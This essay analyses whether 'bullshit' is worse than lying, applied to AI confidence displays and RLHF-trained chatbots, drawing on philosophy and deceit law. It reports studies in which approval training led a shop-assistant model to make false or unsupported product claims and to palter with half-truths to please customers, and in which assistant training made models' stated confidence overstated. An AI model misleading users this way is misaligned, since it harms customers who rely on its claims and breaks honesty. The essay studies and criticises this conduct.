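After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further before releasing it, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, a second program learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the language model until its answers get high predicted ratings.

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) blames this stage of training for confident falsehoods. For example, a chatbot without access to any shipping records may say that a package should arrive within three to five business days. Raters tend to like complete, fluent answers and mark down "I don't know", so the training favors an invented answer. DeVilling calls the result "structural indifference". Because the training doesn't reward truth, it can produce bullshit without anyone being a bullshitter or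 intending to mislead.

This argument resembles the one about outcome-optimized confidence, where displays A and B met the objective equally well. But it overstates the case against human feedback. Raters who notice a false answer can mark it down, so truth affects the score wherever they can recognize it. The paper is conceptual and has no data on how often they recognize false answers. Developers can also choose what the comparisons reward. *LoVeC* (2025) describes a method that trains a language model to attach confidence scores to the statements in a long answer. The model learns from pairs of better and worse outputs, as in ordinary preference training, but fact-checking determines which output is better.

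DeVilling also separates a model's calibration from how it expresses itself. Suppose a model gives an answer about the invention of the steam engine a 60% chance of being right, and such answers are right 60% of the time. If it then writes, without hedging, that Thomas Newcomen invented the first practical steam engine in 1712, the reader never learns about the 60%. The inflater's display has the same gap between what the system computed and what the user sees, but the inflater put it there on purpose.

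### The Bullshit Index

Liang and his co-authors tried to measure how far a model's statements depend on what it represents as true. For each statement they need a belief p, which is the probability the model gives to the statement being true, and a claim y, which is 1 if the model's answer asserted the statement and 0 if it denied it. The Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q))

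Here μ₁ is the average belief for statements the model asserted, μ₀ is the average for those it denied, σ is the standard deviation of all beliefs, and q is the share of statements it asserted. The quantity r is the ordinary correlation between belief and claim, where a claim is either 0 or 1. An index near 1 means that claims are almost unrelated to beliefs.

The score depends on the absolute value of r, so a model that always asserted the opposite of what it believed would score low, just like a sincere one. This follows Frankfurt's view that liars are guided by the truth. According to the *Machine Bullshit* project page, the sign of r distinguishes the two, since r is close to +1 for truthful answers and close to −1 for systematic lying.

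To find p, Liang and colleagues asked the model a separate multiple-choice question, such as whether a product has a certain feature, and recorded the probability it gave to each option. To find y, they had another language model read the original answer and classify what it claimed. They caution that these probabilities may not capture all of a model's uncertainty.

### The shop assistant

Their main experiment used an imaginary online shop. A customer sees three products and their prices and asks a chatbot which ones have some feature, such as an OLED screen. Only the chatbot has the product details. The researchers wrote three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios, in which the details said that the cheapest product had the feature, said that it lacked it, or didn't say either way. They ran the scenarios on a small language model, Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF that rewarded customer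 satisfaction.

| What the details said about the feature | Assistant claimed the product had it, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama-2-7b, an older model of similar size, changed in much the same way. Its unsupported claims rose from 22.3% to 79.1% when the details didn't show whether the product had the feature, and its false claims rose from 18.8% to 70.9% when the product lacked it.

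The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355. The researchers found that the model's beliefs about the products had not worsened correspondingly. It could still answer the multiple-choice questions, but what it told customers depended much less on those answers. They describe the model as no longer committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

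The two lower rows of the table show different faults. When the details don't mention a feature, an assistant that claims it anyway resembles the optimizer, who has no opinion that her number could contradict. When the details show that the feature is missing, the claim looks more like a lie, or like the advertisements that Frankfurt came to regard as both lies and bullshit. Training increased the unsupported claims by 64 percentage points and the contradicted ones by 56. After training, the assistant was still 30 points more likely to claim a feature that was present than one that was absent, so it had not become wholly indifferent to the truth.

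The index doesn't separate these faults well. Suppose a shop assistant's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and she says a product has a feature whenever her belief is above 0.5. Her claims depend only on her beliefs, but her index is about 0.13 because a yes-or-no claim can't follow a graded belief exactly. If she lowers her cutoff to 0.1, her index rises to 0.48. Her beliefs still determine her claims, but she now asserts things she thinks are probably false, which is closer to lying than to indifference. Changing the cutoff could therefore raise the index by as much as RLHF did.

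Another result in the paper avoids some of this difficulty. The three versions of each scenario differ only in what the assistant knew, so any difference in its claims must come from that knowledge. The researchers measured this dependence with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, and found that it fell from 0.575 to 0.269. This measure is fairly close to Stokke and Fallis's 2025 test of whether a speaker is guided by the truth.

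### Misleading without false claims

The researchers also looked for four forms of misleading language: empty rhetoric; weasel words such as "many experts say"; unverified claims; and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. In one scenario, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Two of the three products had one, and the details for the third, the cheapest, didn't specify the filter type. Before RLHF, the assistant named the two with the filter and said which of them cost less. Afterwards, it praised the cheapest product and said it "may meet your requirement".

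All four forms became more common in the shop after training. Paltering, the use of half-truths, rose the most, by 57.8%. Customers were also happier with the assistant, and more than 80% of its replies got the highest satisfaction rating. Yet paltering was now linked to a larger loss for the buyer, 0.89 on the paper's scale of purchase quality, compared with 0.49 before training.

People find these forms hard to recognize. The researchers had 1,200 participants judge replies from a separate set of scenarios, with ten people assessing each reply for each form. Agreement ranged from 0.03 for weasel words to 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model that did the main labeling matched the majority of human judges in 70% to 90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of the judges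 agreed. The low agreement among people is a reason to treat the counts of rhetorical forms cautiously, but it doesn't affect the index, which relies on a plainer question about what the assistant claimed.

Asking models to reason step by step before answering increased empty rhetoric and paltering, and telling them to serve a company as well as the user increased all four forms. Neither instruction clearly changed the index for the two larger models tested, which was already 0.95 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.99 for GPT-4o. Those values are hard to interpret. The researchers used only scenarios in which the model had been told something unfavorable, such as that a fund was risky, and checked whether it disclosed this. If a model believes nearly all the facts it is given, its beliefs barely vary, which makes any correlation with them hard to estimate. The paper also prints correlations for these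 models that are ten times too large for the index values beside them.

### Newer models

The two models in the shop experiment were small and are now several generations old, and nobody seems to have published the index for the leading models of 2026. Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, offer related evidence from three newer open models. They gave each model 210 questions, each with four possible answers, and told it to play a truth-teller, a liar or a "bullshitter", someone who speaks without regard for whether his words are true.

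As truth-tellers, the models were right at least 99.9% of the time, and as liars they were wrong at least 96% of the time. In the third role, their results varied widely. Google's Gemma-4-e4b chose the correct answer 11.9% of the time, Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-9b 41.2% and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B 76.1%, compared with 25% for random guessing. So Gemma mostly avoided the correct answer, as a liar would, while GPT-OSS usually gave it.

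A score away from 25% doesn't prove concern for the truth. A bullshitter who picks whatever sounds most impressive could be right much more or much less often than chance, depending on how the wrong answers are worded. Morales and colleagues also expected the bullshitter role to need the least reasoning, because a bullshitter doesn't have to keep track of the truth. But all three models wrote more reasoning as bullshitters than as truth-tellers, and Qwen wrote about four times as much. In some of this reasoning, the models were trying to work out what the role required. The experiment shows how models act out indifference to the truth on request, but it provides little evidence about whether ordinary training makes them indifferent.

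### The confidence a model states

Language models can give a percentage confidence in their own answers, and further training affects that number too. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models before and after their developers trained them as assistants, using four-option questions on 57 subjects. Based on the probabilities the models assigned to the options, their expected calibration errors were between 0.04 and 0.10 before this training and between 0.11 and 0.42 after it, even though the assistants answered more questions correctly.

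The original models were well calibrated, which complicates the Glasgow argument. Training a model to predict text penalizes it according to the probability it gave the word that came next. The penalty is normally the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper, so it rewards accurate probabilities about text. These are not always accurate probabilities about the world, but the two coincide when the text is an exam question followed by its correct answer. Training that did not separately target truth therefore produced fairly accurate probabilities, and the later training meant to make the models more helpful made those probabilities less accurate.

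Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models to state, as a percentage, how confident they were in each of the four options. Averaged across the six models, the ECE of these stated numbers rose from 0.39 to 0.61 with the further training. Stated confidence was also 18 points higher on average when the conversation presented an answer as the model's own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. Changing the apparent author doesn't change whether an answer is right, so the number depends partly on something unrelated to truth.

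The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human approval, because the developers also trained the assistants on example answers. The researchers cite more direct evidence from Leng and colleagues, who found that programs that predict human ratings often gave higher scores to confident answers, whether or not the answers were correct. Training a language model to score well with such a program rewards it for sounding sure.

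*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) studied models that had already had this kind of training and traced much of their overstated confidence to a small group of internal components that respond little to whether an answer is correct. Adjusting only ten of these components improved calibration considerably. The study didn't examine the same models before that training, so it doesn't show whether RLHF created the problem or strengthened it.

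Rewarding calibration directly may not fix it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) studied training that penalizes overconfidence. The models initially used only a few confidence values and rarely gave low ones, so the training had few low values to reward. They learned to shift among a few values until their average confidence roughly matched their accuracy, without learning to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

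### Applying the index to a display

Liang and his co-authors designed their index for yes-or-no claims and did not apply it to displayed percentages. A simple extension treats the calibrated probability as the belief and the displayed number as the claim, and uses the ordinary correlation between them. The table shows the results for the earlier example with four kinds of question. The last column gives the average displayed number divided by the average true probability.

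| Display | Numbers shown | Index | Average shown ÷ average true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 55%, 65%, 75%, 90% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Every number 10 points higher | 65%, 75%, 85%, 100% | 0 | 1.14 |
| Calibrated, last two kinds merged | 55%, 65%, 82.5%, 82.5% | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| A | 55%, 80%, 80%, 90% | 0.11 | 1.07 |
| B | 10%, 99%, 80%, 85% | 0.38 | 0.96 |

A display that overstates every number by 10 points gets a perfect score of 0, because correlation ignores a uniform shift. The inflater's rule of adding 1 to the log-odds also scores below 0.01, although it overstates these answers by 15 points on average. This is partly the right result, because the index is supposed to measure indifference and the inflater is a liar whose numbers follow the truth closely. But the sign of the correlation is supposed to distinguish sincere speakers from liars, and it is positive for her. It can identify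 liars who reverse the truth, but not those who exaggerate it. A lie about a yes-or-no claim has to be a reversal, whereas a percentage can be false and still rise and fall with the truth.

The merged display is perfectly calibrated, but it scores worse than the inflated one because it doesn't distinguish between two kinds of answer. A display that always shows 95%, like the one that did so well in the Stanford group's appendix, has no score because a constant number can't be correlated with anything. The same is true of the loan software that reports 70% for every applicant.

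DeVilling has suggested a different measure, the ratio of how confidently an answer is expressed to how well the evidence supports it. A ratio well above 1 would indicate overreach. DeVilling intends it as a guide for training, and it is not yet a working measure, but the last column of the table gives a rough version for displays. This version detects the general inflation that the index misses, but it makes B look nearly perfect because B's huge understatement on the first kind of question offsets its overstatement on the second. Separate ratios for each kind would reveal both errors.

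A better measure would have to report the size of the errors separately from how the numbers respond to the truth. Even then, a finished display shows only part of what matters. A and B suit an outcome objective equally well, so a designer who cares only about the user's decisions is equally indifferent to accuracy whichever one she happens to find. Yet her index would be 0.11 or 0.38 depending on which she found, and 0 if she found the calibrated display.

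To detect the designer's indifference to accuracy, a tester would have to change how often the AI is right on one kind of question, keep the user the same, and let the designer choose the display again. If accuracy on the second kind rose from 65% to 75%, the designer of A would have no reason to change her 80%, while the inflater and an honest reporter would both raise their numbers. The change has to be large enough to matter, since a display that rounds to the nearest 10% may stay the same after a small one even if its designer cares about accuracy. The designer also has to choose again because the Stanford formula, once fitted, always shows a higher number when the AI is more confident, whether or not accuracy played any part in setting its two parameters.

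### Chatbot text and tuned numbers

Approval training and outcome optimization are most alike in their objectives. Approval training scores a reply by how people rate it, and outcome optimization scores a number by what people do after seeing it. Neither objective has a separate term for the accuracy of the output people see. In both cases the output also looks like an ordinary report, so people may take it for one.

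The two objectives differ in how much the truth affects them. The shop assistant could earn a top rating with a false claim because the customer rated the conversation before living with the purchase. An outcome objective depends on whether the final answer turns out to be right. This is close to the remedy that the *Machine Bullshit* project page recommends, in which people give feedback only after seeing a simulation of what would follow from the chatbot's advice. The page reports that this greatly reduced the problem. In the shop, judging by results discourages false claims because a false claim about a feature usually leads to a bad purchase. But a false confidence number can lead to a good decision, and then judging by results encourages this other kind of bullshit.

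It is also easier to tell who is responsible for a tuned number. Whether a language model has beliefs or aims is still in dispute, and to find out what a chatbot "believed" when it praised the wrong vacuum cleaner, researchers had to ask the chatbot. A tuned number doesn't raise that problem, because it comes from a two-parameter formula that an engineer fitted to recorded reactions. The engineer can say what the formula was for. An auditor can check its output against a record of which answers were right and, if the designers kept the calibrated number, can see how far they moved it.

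## Is indifference to truth morally worse than a deliberate false report?

Suppose an auditor checks two tuned displays and finds both overconfident by the same amount. The inflater knowingly raised her calibrated numbers, while the optimizer never checked whether hers were accurate. Most people would probably blame the inflater more, because she knew her numbers were inflated. Frankfurt's view suggests that the optimizer is more to blame, because she is the bullshitter and he called bullshit "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are".

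### Frankfurt's argument

Frankfurt begins with people's reasons for speaking. For most of us, the fact that a statement is false is a reason not to make it, though often a weak one. Augustine's real liar, who loves deceiving, treats the falsity as a reason to make the statement. A bullshitter doesn't treat it as a reason for or against.

A liar has to keep track of the truth, because her lie must fit the other facts that her listener knows or might discover. A man who falsely tells his wife that he was working late has to remember which of his colleagues she is likely to meet. An honest speaker also has to find out how things are, so Frankfurt compares the two to players on opposite sides of the same game. The bullshitter attends only to what it suits him to say. If he does this often enough, his normal habit of paying attention to the facts may weaken or disappear. Frankfurt considers bullshit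 a greater enemy of the truth than lying because lying doesn't make a person unfit to tell the truth in the same way.

Frankfurt's conclusion is broader than his argument. His argument is about what bullshitting does to the speaker's character, but "enemy of the truth" suggests damage to what everyone else knows. People who ask whether bullshit is worse than lying may instead be asking how badly it wrongs the listener.

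Damage to a speaker's judgment or character, serious wrongs to individuals, and harm to public knowledge can occur separately. A man who talks bullshit all day to people who never believe him may ruin his own judgment without misinforming anyone. A landlord who lies once about a faulty boiler gravely wrongs his tenant, though he hardly harms public knowledge and still grasps the facts as well as before. If a thousand people innocently repeat a false statistic, the public becomes less well informed even though none of them has a bad character or has seriously wronged anyone.

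### The speaker's character

Reitsma sums up the argument about habit as the claim that bullshitting makes people "stupider". He finds, to his surprise, that it is mainly a warning about prudence, because bullshitters are the first to suffer from their own poor judgment. He also thinks it misses many of the worst offenders. Winnie, who knew that the weight-loss pill was unproven, has good judgment, and even Edwina had to study her audience. Anyone who wants to bullshit successfully has a constant incentive to keep track of some part of reality.

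Frankfurt worries about people who are indifferent to truth on every subject. Reitsma thinks such people are much rarer than those who are indifferent to it on one subject, though he admits he knows a few who have bullshitted so much that they seem out of practice at working out what is true.

A designer who optimizes a display for outcomes is unlikely to lose the habit of attending to the truth, because her method depends on accurate records. But she may lose the narrower ability to say how reliable her system is. The inflater's software calculates that figure every time before raising it, so the inflater could switch to an honest display by deleting one rule. The optimizer has no such figure to switch to, and after a few products built this way, her company may have no calibrated version, no tests for one and no staff who are used to asking for one. This is the nearest thing in an organization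 to the lost habit that Frankfurt describes, but a company with a record of past cases can reverse it fairly easily.

Attention to the facts is also only one part of good character. A liar may have plenty of it and use it against people who trust her. Frankfurt mentions in a footnote that Augustine divided lies into eight kinds and ranked the lie told for the love of deceiving as less serious than three of the others. If hostility to truth were all that made a lie serious, that kind would rank as the worst, so Augustine must have considered something else as well. The argument about habit shows at most that constant bullshitting damages a person's ability to find things out more than lying does.

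### Public knowledge

A better argument against bullshit is that people can learn less from it than from consistent lies. Suppose there are two guides at a fork in the road. One always sends travelers the wrong way, and the other says whatever comes into his head. The second guide is right about half the time, so he says more true things than the first. But travelers who have figured out the first guide can always arrive by taking the other road, while nothing the second guide says helps them choose.

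The inflater resembles the first guide, since users who know her rule can correct for it, and the optimizer may resemble the second. This gives a sense in which bullshit is the greater enemy of truth, and it doesn't depend on anybody's habits. But the lie's advantage helps only people who know that the speaker is lying and how. Most liars mix their lies with true statements, so their listeners can't just reverse everything they hear.

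Bullshit also takes less effort to produce. Frankfurt says that a lie inserts one falsehood at a particular point in a set of beliefs, whereas someone who bullshits his way through a situation is prepared to fake the surroundings too. In *Bullshit in Politics Pays*, Gibbons explains why politicians often find bullshit worthwhile. In his example, Jessie invents vicious rumors about her opponent, James, while James shares rumors about Jessie that he found online and has not checked. His rumors might be true, but only by accident. Checking a rumor takes time that a candidate could spend on something else, and the answer may be unwelcome, while passing it on takes a moment. If enough politicians do what suits them individually, more misinformation circulates and everyone is worse off.

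Some writers see indifference to truth as a danger to society as a whole. In *When is bullshit real bullshit?* (Dublin Review of Books, 2026), the philosopher Quassim Cassam quotes a postscript in which Frankfurt calls such indifference "extremely dangerous" because civilized life depends on respect for the difference between true and false. *A Thomistic Theory of Bullshit* (2022), a chapter in a book on the ethics of lying, describes widespread indifference to truth as a "structural sin" that creates the conditions for gross injustice. Both claims are about a whole culture, so they don't show that a single indifferent statement does more damage than a single lie.

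Cassam doubts Frankfurt's ranking of bullshit as worse than lying. Hitler and Goebbels used deliberate, colossal lies to promote policies that killed millions. Cassam thinks bullshitters look relatively harmless beside them, since a bullshitter need not be taken seriously. The example refutes the idea that bullshit is always worse, but it compares ordinary bullshitters with the worst liars in history, who had a state and an army. A propagandist who will say anything that serves his cause, true or false, may also be bullshitting when he knowingly lies.

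People can ignore bullshit only if they recognize it. One of the essay's examples is Donald Trump telling guests at his Florida estate that Walt Disney had made the tiles in one of its bedrooms. When his butler protested that this was untrue, Trump laughed and said, "Who cares?" A boast like that is easy to discount, but a patient has no obvious reason to discount a percentage shown beside a diagnosis.

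Cassam also discusses a number chosen for its effect, the Leave campaign's claim before Britain's 2016 referendum that the country sent the EU £350 million a week. That was the gross figure, and the net figure was closer to £175 million. Dominic Cummings, who helped run the campaign, said they used the larger number to start an argument, expecting most voters to find even the smaller one too high. Cassam questions whether anything so strategic is really bullshit, although Frankfurt accepted that bullshit could be carefully crafted. Either way, the false impression did less to keep people from the truth than it might have, because the plan depended on opponents disputing the figure in public. An outcome-optimized display, by contrast, generally works best when nobody disputes it.

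Cova explains the threat to public knowledge without relying on the speaker's attitude. If bullshit is just a symptom of indifference, he argues, then the indifference causes all the damage and the bullshit itself explains none of it. He instead traces the threat to bullshit's appeal, which is that it seems interesting or comforting until somebody examines it. People who enjoy it therefore have a motive not to look closer and to resent those who do, so bullshit can cause indifference to truth as well as result from it.

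People who produce bullshit don't need to be especially careless about truth either. In Cova's example, professors who despise exaggeration still write in reference letters that every student is outstanding, because an honest letter would put their own students at a disadvantage. He doubts that appeals to individual virtue will help much when the incentives are this strong.

The precision of a confidence number can have an effect similar to the excitement of a miracle cure, because someone who reads "92%" may feel that the checking has already been done. She would feel the same whether the number came from the inflater or the optimizer, so on this account it matters little which of them was lying. The comparison with reference letters may also hold. If customers buy whichever assistant seems most confident, a company that shows modest, accurate numbers will lose sales, and even conscientious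 designers will feel pressure to raise theirs.

### The wrong to the listener

The liar arguably treats the listener worse than the bullshitter does. She wants him to believe something she thinks is false, and she uses his trust to make him believe it. The bullshitter doesn't have that aim and may tell him the truth. If James's rumor about Jessie happens to be true, the voters who believe it are lucky and he hasn't deceived them about her, but he has still misled them about whether he had any grounds for it.

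People's reactions seem to fit this ranking. Frankfurt observes that we tend to meet bullshit with an irritated shrug and lies with a sense of violation, perhaps because a lie feels more like a personal affront. He leaves the explanation "as an exercise for the reader". Cova cites a 2023 study by the psychologist John Petrocelli and two colleagues in support.

However, our tolerance of something is weak evidence about whether it is wrong. Cova thinks we tolerate bullshit largely because we enjoy it, which is no reason to think it wrongs the listener less. Reitsma adds that the stakes matter. A white lie about his clothes would anger him less than a sustained effort to sell him an untested pill, even if the sellers never lied.

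Reitsma also argues that bullshitting is morally worse than lying in one respect, because it is harder to expose. On his account, bullshitters only insinuate, so they can always answer, "I never actually said that!" An accuser must first prove what they meant to suggest and then prove that it was false. Exposing them therefore takes other people extra time, and society usually needs stiffer penalties to deter wrongs that are hard to detect.

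His argument about deterrence supports a heavier penalty more clearly than a harsher moral judgment. City officials may set a high fine for littering at night because they catch so few offenders, without thinking that littering is worse after dark. The extra work for other people is a real harm, but it comes from insinuation rather than indifference to truth, and both of our designers can use insinuation. The words "AI confidence" never quite state that the number is the chance of a correct answer, so the inflater could deny having promised that as easily as the optimizer could.

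Reitsma also doubts that anyone can divide the blame precisely when people deceive together. In his story, a third member of the advertising team, Ed, lies when someone asks whether the pill has passed scientific tests. Reitsma considers Ed, Winnie and Edwina equally culpable, since all three made the commercial that cost customers their money. He adds that Edwina could hardly stay as she is for long, because as soon as somebody asked her whether the pill was safe, she would notice that she had read no studies. From then on she would have to confess, lie or knowingly mislead. An optimizer is in the same position once a customer asks what the percentage means.

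### Intention and recklessness in law

Courts have long compared people who know they are doing wrong with people who don't care whether they are, and their conclusions differ between branches of law.

Criminal law commonly ranks intention above recklessness. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for American state laws, killing someone on purpose or knowingly is murder, while killing someone by consciously ignoring a serious risk is usually manslaughter, a lesser crime. But a reckless killing that shows extreme indifference to human life also counts as murder. A man who fires a gun into a crowded room for fun and kills someone can be guilty of murder even if he wasn't trying to hit anybody.

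If we ranked designers this way, the inflater would rank as worse than the optimizer because she knows her numbers are false. An optimizer who realizes her percentages may be badly wrong and displays them anyway would be reckless, and one who never considered this would be at most negligent. The exception suggests that an optimizer could be as blameworthy as the inflater when the stakes are high enough, for instance if doctors used the display to choose doses of a dangerous drug.

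English judges have taken a different approach to deceit, the civil wrong of causing someone a loss by a fraudulent statement. In the Court of Appeal's *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), Lord Justice Cotton held that a plaintiff could succeed by showing that the defendants either knew their statements were untrue or did not care whether they were true.

The leading case is the House of Lords' decision in *Derry v Peek* (1889). The directors of a tram company in Plymouth issued a prospectus saying that the company had the right to use steam power instead of horses. That right depended on the consent of the Board of Trade, a government department, which later allowed steam only on certain stretches of track. The company failed, and Sir Henry Peek, who had bought shares, sued the directors.

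Lord Herschell said that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker makes it knowingly, without belief in its truth, or "recklessly, careless whether it be true or false". He regarded recklessness as one way of lacking belief, since a person who doesn't care whether something is true can't really believe it. An honest belief is a complete defense, even if the speaker had poor grounds for it. The directors had honestly believed that they could use steam, so Peek lost. But Herschell added that a person who shut his eyes to the facts, or purposely avoided asking about them, would be "just as fraudulent" as one who knowingly lied.

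Two years later, in *Angus v Clifford* (1891), Lord Justice Bowen explained that "not caring" meant "indifference to the truth", not a failure to take care. Philosophers would use the same phrase a century later to define bullshit. Judges have also applied the idea to defamation. Alexi's *What is the test for recklessness with the truth?* reproduces a Canadian judgment quoting Lord Diplock, who said that the law treats a person who publishes a falsehood without considering or caring whether it is true "as if he knew it to be false". According to a March 2026 update to LawTeacher's case summary *Derry v Peek*, the 1889 test is still good law.

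The judges drew roughly the same line as Frankfurt. They would not hold the sincere but sloppy astrologer liable for deceit, however unreasonable her beliefs, though Moberger would call her a bullshitter. "Never checks" can therefore describe several different kinds of people. The table applies both legal models to the designers.

| Designer | Ranked by intention | In the tort of deceit |
|---|---|---|
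| Overrides a calibrated number that she knows | Most serious | Fraudulent: she knows the number is false |
| Never checks, and knows she has no idea whether the number is accurate | Reckless, so less serious | Fraudulent: she has no honest belief |
| Suspects the number is too high and avoids looking | Reckless, so less serious | Fraudulent: she has shut her eyes |
| Never checks, but sincerely believes the number | Negligent at most | Not fraudulent |

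According to a standard textbook by Prosser and Keeton, a person who asserts a fact while aware that he doesn't know it does intend to deceive, mainly about "the extent of his information". Krivosha (1986) cites the textbook in *Nielsen v. Adams*, a decision of the Nebraska Supreme Court. A man considering buying a house had asked whether there had been water anywhere else in the basement, and the owner replied, "Absolutely not." A few weeks after the buyer moved in, the spring rains flooded the basement, and he found that the wall studs behind the paneling had rotted. The court ordered a new trial because the judge had wrongly told the jury to look for an intention to deceive as something separate from knowledge or recklessness.

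That is close to Frankfurt's idea that bullshitters misrepresent what they are up to. The optimizer's "80%" suggests that somebody has measured how reliable the answer is. Nobody has, so users get a false impression even if the answer does have an 80% chance of being right.

None of these cases involved a confidence display, and a user who sued over one would have to prove more than indifference. Under Krivosha's list of requirements, the user must also have reasonably relied on the false statement and suffered damage as a result. A user who made a better decision because of a false number might therefore have no claim. But good motives would not excuse the designer in either court.

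A designer may also start out sincere and learn the truth later. In *AIC Ltd v ITS Testing Services (UK) Ltd ('the Kriti Palm')* (2006), an inspection company certified the quality of a gasoline cargo and then failed to tell its client about information that cast doubt on the certificate. The English Court of Appeal held that the client could establish deliberate concealment but not deceit. An optimizer who discovers after the launch that her numbers are too high is in a worse position than the inspectors, who had issued only one certificate, because each use of her display produces a new statement that she can no longer honestly believe.

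The law of deceit doesn't prove that lying and indifference are equally blameworthy. Its main purpose is to decide who should bear a loss, and an investor loses the same money whether the writer of the prospectus lied or didn't care if it was true. In an earlier case that Herschell discussed in the House of Lords, Lord Cairns said that people who assert things in ignorance are as responsible as liars "in a civil point of view", which allows that their moral responsibility may differ. According to the textbook that Krivosha quotes, the speaker's ultimate purpose can also matter when a court awards punitive damages, which are meant to punish.

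Still, deceit is a closer model for confidence displays than homicide. A reckless driver doesn't want a pedestrian in his path, but a reckless company director, like a liar, wants investors to act on what he tells them. The director and the liar differ only in whether they know that the statement is false. The inflater and the optimizer differ in the same way, since both show a number to change what the user does. The comparison supports treating a designer who knows that she hasn't checked as much the same kind of wrongdoer as the inflater, but it doesn't support treating her as a worse one.

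### One display, many users

A designer picks an objective once, and the software then produces every number users see, whereas a speaker usually has to decide again what to tell each listener.

Automation removes one of Frankfurt's contrasts between lying and bullshit. His liar has to craft each falsehood to fit the facts around it, while his bullshitter works more freely. But the inflater writes her rule once, and it then generates a million false percentages, each fitted to the true one, with no further effort, so automated lies can spread as easily as bullshit.

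The argument about character is also much weaker here. A person grows careless about truth by bullshitting repeatedly, but a designer may choose an objective once and not think about it again for a year. Her character doesn't get worse each time someone uses the app. If a bad habit develops, it will be the company's habit of choosing objectives this way for one product after another.

Copying a misleading confidence display increases the harm to public knowledge, whether its designer is lying or bullshitting. Suppose an answer is 60% likely to be right, and a thousand independent advisers judge it carelessly, each equally likely to say 80% or 40%. Their average will almost certainly be within two points of 60%, so anyone who asks enough of them will get close to the right figure. If a thousand people instead use copies of one display that shows 80%, they will all report 80%, and asking more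 of them will only make the error look better supported.

A copied display also leaves a record that an auditor can compare with the outcomes, but it is harder to prove what the designer had in mind. If the inflater kept her calibrated numbers, an auditor can use them to show that she misreported deliberately, but the optimizer has no second set of numbers to find.

A single decision can wrong everyone who relies on it. The tram company's prospectus, for example, was one document addressed to anyone with money to invest. Lord Herschell told the House of Lords that people who issue such documents ought to be vigilant about their accuracy. He saw much to be said for making this moral duty a legal one, though he thought only Parliament could do so. His reasoning would also apply to a company that shows confidence numbers to the public, and to a designer who sincerely believes her numbers but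 has never checked them.

The number of cases also affects what a designer can claim not to know. An adviser who guesses one percentage can truthfully say that it might be right. But an optimizer who displays numbers for thousands of different kinds of answer, with nothing in her objective to tie them to accuracy, can be practically certain that many are wrong, even though she can't say which. Adding users doesn't have this effect by itself. If she were 90% sure of a single figure and showed it to a million people, she would still be 90% sure that she was misinforming none of them.

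So an optimizer with a large and varied system knows nearly as much about whether her displayed numbers are false as the inflater, who doesn't look at individual numbers either. The remaining difference counts against the inflater, because she has the right number for each user when she shows the wrong one.

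## Which harms the person relying on the number more?

The inflater and the optimizer may be about equally to blame but harm their users to different degrees. Someone who relies on a display for months finds out whether many of its answers were right, and she can sometimes use that record to work out the true numbers from the displayed ones. The harm from a distorted display depends largely on whether she can do this and how long it takes.

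### What a user can recover

In the earlier example, the AI answers four kinds of question correctly 55%, 65%, 75% and 90% of the time. If the inflater adds 1 to the log-odds, the display shows 77%, 83%, 89% and 96%. A user who keeps a record will find that the answers marked 83% are right 65% of the time, and she can correct the other three numbers in the same way. After that, the inflation does her no harm. Display A, which shows 80% for both the second and third kinds, is closer to the truth on average. But she can learn from her record only that answers marked 80% are right 70% of the time, and she cannot separate the 65% cases from the 75% ones.

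The merger doesn't harm a user who is right 60% of the time on her own, since she should accept both kinds of answer anyway. A user who is right 70% of the time should accept the 75% answers and reject the 65% ones, but display A prevents her from doing so.

| Display | Numbers shown | Ranking score | True rates a user can recover | Best accuracy for a user who is right 70% of the time alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
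| Calibrated | 55%, 65%, 75%, 90% | 0.68 | All four | 76.25% |
| Inflated by a fixed rule | 77%, 83%, 89%, 96% | 0.68 | All four | 76.25% |
| A | 55%, 80%, 80%, 90% | 0.66 | 55%, 70%, 70%, 90% | 75% |
| B | 10%, 99%, 80%, 85% | 0.57 | All four | 76.25% |

The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher number than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A useless display scores 0.5. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) use this score to measure metacognitive sensitivity, which they distinguish from calibration. Engineers can often fix poor calibration by relabeling the numbers, but to improve sensitivity they usually have to change the model or its training. A low ranking score doesn't always mean that information is lost. Display B scores low, but a user can still learn what each of its numbers means.

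A result David Blackwell published in 1951 explains why merging can't help a user who has learned to read her display. Her corrected numbers are 55%, 70%, 70% and 90% with display A, and 55%, 65%, 75% and 90% with the calibrated display. The two sets have the same average, but the second is more spread out. Blackwell showed that anyone who uses accurate probabilities sensibly does at least as well with the more spread-out set, whatever she has to decide.

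Liars and bullshitters can each produce either sort of display. An inflater who has all four calibrated numbers is lying if she shows 80% for the two middle kinds because she wants users to believe it, and the result is display A. An optimizer who never calculated a calibrated number may arrive at the same four figures by trial and error, and her users lose exactly as much. She may also arrive at a display that users can decode, since the Stanford formula always gives a more reliable answer a higher number. A fixed rule can also give different cases the same displayed number if the inflation is large. Adding 4 to the log-odds turns 90% and 95% into 99.8% and 99.9%, and a screen that rounds to whole numbers shows both as 100%.

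The designer's motive does affect how likely it is that two kinds of answer that differ in reliability will get the same confidence number. If the numbers are optimized only for their effect on decisions, nothing in the objective favors giving the two kinds different numbers when users treat them alike. A designer who inflates every number by a modest fixed rule, however, will still give them different numbers, even without intending to.

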